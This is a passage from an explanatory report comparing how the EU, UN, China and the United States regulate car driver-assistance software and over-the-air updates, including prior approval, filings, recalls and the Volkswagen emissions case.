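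That text requires a safety management system, a safety case, tests on tracks and roads, and monitoring in service. The driving system should be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The United States can't simply copy the text into its own standards, because an assessor has to judge whether the maker's evidence is good enough, and US law requires a test whose result a maker can predict with certainty. The UN has prepared a parallel text for countries outside its approval system, such as the United States and China, but each country would have to turn it into national law.

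The EU's AI Act, a general law passed in 2024, adds little to this. It classes AI that serves as a safety component in products such as cars as high-risk, but exempts cars from nearly all the usual duties for high-risk AI. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Lawmakers wanted to avoid making carmakers prove the same thing to two authorities. A pedestrian-detecting network therefore gets only as much scrutiny as vehicle law provides. A dashboard chatbot that controls nothing important is not a safety component, so the Act's ordinary duty to tell people they are talking to a machine still applies.

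### China: filing, testing and advertising

China also approves vehicle models before sale, through its industry ministry. On 28 February 2025 the ministry and the country's market regulator, which oversees recalls, issued a joint notice on connected cars. The notice requires makers to file over-the-air updates with the ministry before sending them. If an update changes technical characteristics that the ministry approved, the maker must get approval again before sending it. An update that lets the car drive without supervision needs specific permission. Repairing a defect over the air counts as a recall, as in the United States.

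The half-second delay would probably require only a filing, with evidence that the maker had tested the change. A filing is weaker than an approval, but it gives officials a record of the change and a chance to ask about it before any crash. Neither the American nor the European system guarantees this for every update.

A month after the notice, three students died in the Xiaomi SU7 crash. On 16 April 2025 the ministry called in about 60 car-industry representatives. It told them to stop testing unfinished driver assistance on customers, to update less often, and to stop using terms such as "autonomous driving" for systems that a person must supervise. Several makers soon changed "intelligent driving" to "assisted driving" in their marketing. In California, Tesla complied more than two years after the state accused it over its product names, though it got a hearing before a judge in that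 time.

China is also introducing compulsory technical standards. One on software updates, similar to UN Regulation No. 156, has applied to newly approved models since January 2026 and gives existing models until 2028 to comply. In September 2025 the ministry published a draft standard for driver assistance, which includes tests on tracks and public roads and checks on the driver's attention. It proposed to apply the standard from 2027. In December 2025 the ministry issued the first permits for cars that let the driver stop supervising. The permits cover two models on specified roads, one at up to 50 km/h in Chongqing and the other at up to 80 km/h in Beijing.

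These rules would cover several of the habits critics object to, such as releasing unfinished software and giving it an exaggerated name. It is harder to tell how well officials enforce them. NHTSA publishes owners' complaints, recall reports and many of its letters to carmakers, and the account of Tesla's crashes depends heavily on them. Chinese authorities publish much less, so an outsider can see that the ministry requires a filing but not how often it objects to one.

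### When approval delays a repair

The strongest argument against prior approval is that it can delay repairs as well as faults. Suppose, using invented numbers, that five in every 100 updates each repair a fault that injures one person every ten days, and that two each introduce an equally dangerous fault that lasts 60 days before anyone withdraws it. Suppose also that an authority takes 30 days to review each update and catches half of the dangerous ones.

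Delaying the five repairs would cause 15 injuries, and stopping one of the two bad updates would prevent six, so the public would be better off without any review. If the authority cleared urgent repairs in three days, the delay would cause only 1.5 injuries, and the review would prevent more injuries than it caused.

A fast route for urgent repairs could still let a faulty one through. Volvo's camera repair was urgent, and a three-day review would probably have approved it, because an examiner could have caught the fault only by thinking of the brake test that Volvo missed.

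Carmakers and authorities can also protect people without new software. In the braking example, the carmaker could switch off driver assistance until the authority had approved a correction, and the driver would still have a working brake pedal. A fault in the brakes themselves is much harder to handle this way.

Later enforcement depends on evidence from the road, so rare faults may injure several people before anyone sees a pattern. Crash reports help only if someone recognises that software was involved, and a crash caused by a half-second delay looks much like an ordinary rear-end collision. NHTSA could learn more by asking carmakers for the dates of software changes with each crash report.

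### Does either system produce safer software?

Americans die on the roads at more than twice the per-capita rate of EU citizens, but this is almost no evidence about software. Americans drive more and in larger vehicles. Morrison notes that about half of US road deaths involve people who were not wearing a seat belt, about a third involve alcohol or drugs, and about 30% involve speeding. These causes would hide any effect of differences in how regulators treat updates.

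The Volkswagen diesel scandal is a better test of prior approval, which prevented neither the fraud nor its spread to millions of cars. European authorities had approved the cars. So had the US Environmental Protection Agency, because American emissions rules, unlike the rules on brakes, require a certificate before sale. Volkswagen deceived both with software that detected when a car was being tested, though deliberate fraud is harder to catch than a mistake. Researchers at West Virginia University noticed the excess emissions by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment. The EU later required its members to test cars already on sale and gave the Commission the power to impose fines.

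Carmakers argue that freedom to innovate also saves lives. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *The Future of NHTSA Post Event Memo* mentions the belief that self-certification makes innovation easier, and Morrison calls the American system probably the best in the world, but neither gives figures. Automatic emergency braking prevents many crashes, and American makers could sell it years before any federal standard existed, which partly supports their case. But the same freedom let Tesla keep selling Autopilot after repeated fatal crashes of the same kind.

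Safety groups want companies to show their evidence earlier. AV STEP, a proposed NHTSA programme, would have offered driverless-car companies a possible route to exemptions in exchange for reporting and public disclosure. The National Safety Council, a non-profit organisation, wanted the programme to be compulsory, arguing that unproven technology should not operate on unpredictable public roads. The carmakers' association replied that for most companies the burden of reporting would outweigh the benefit of joining. NHTSA expected few companies to volunteer, so it withdrew the proposal on the same day it proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement.
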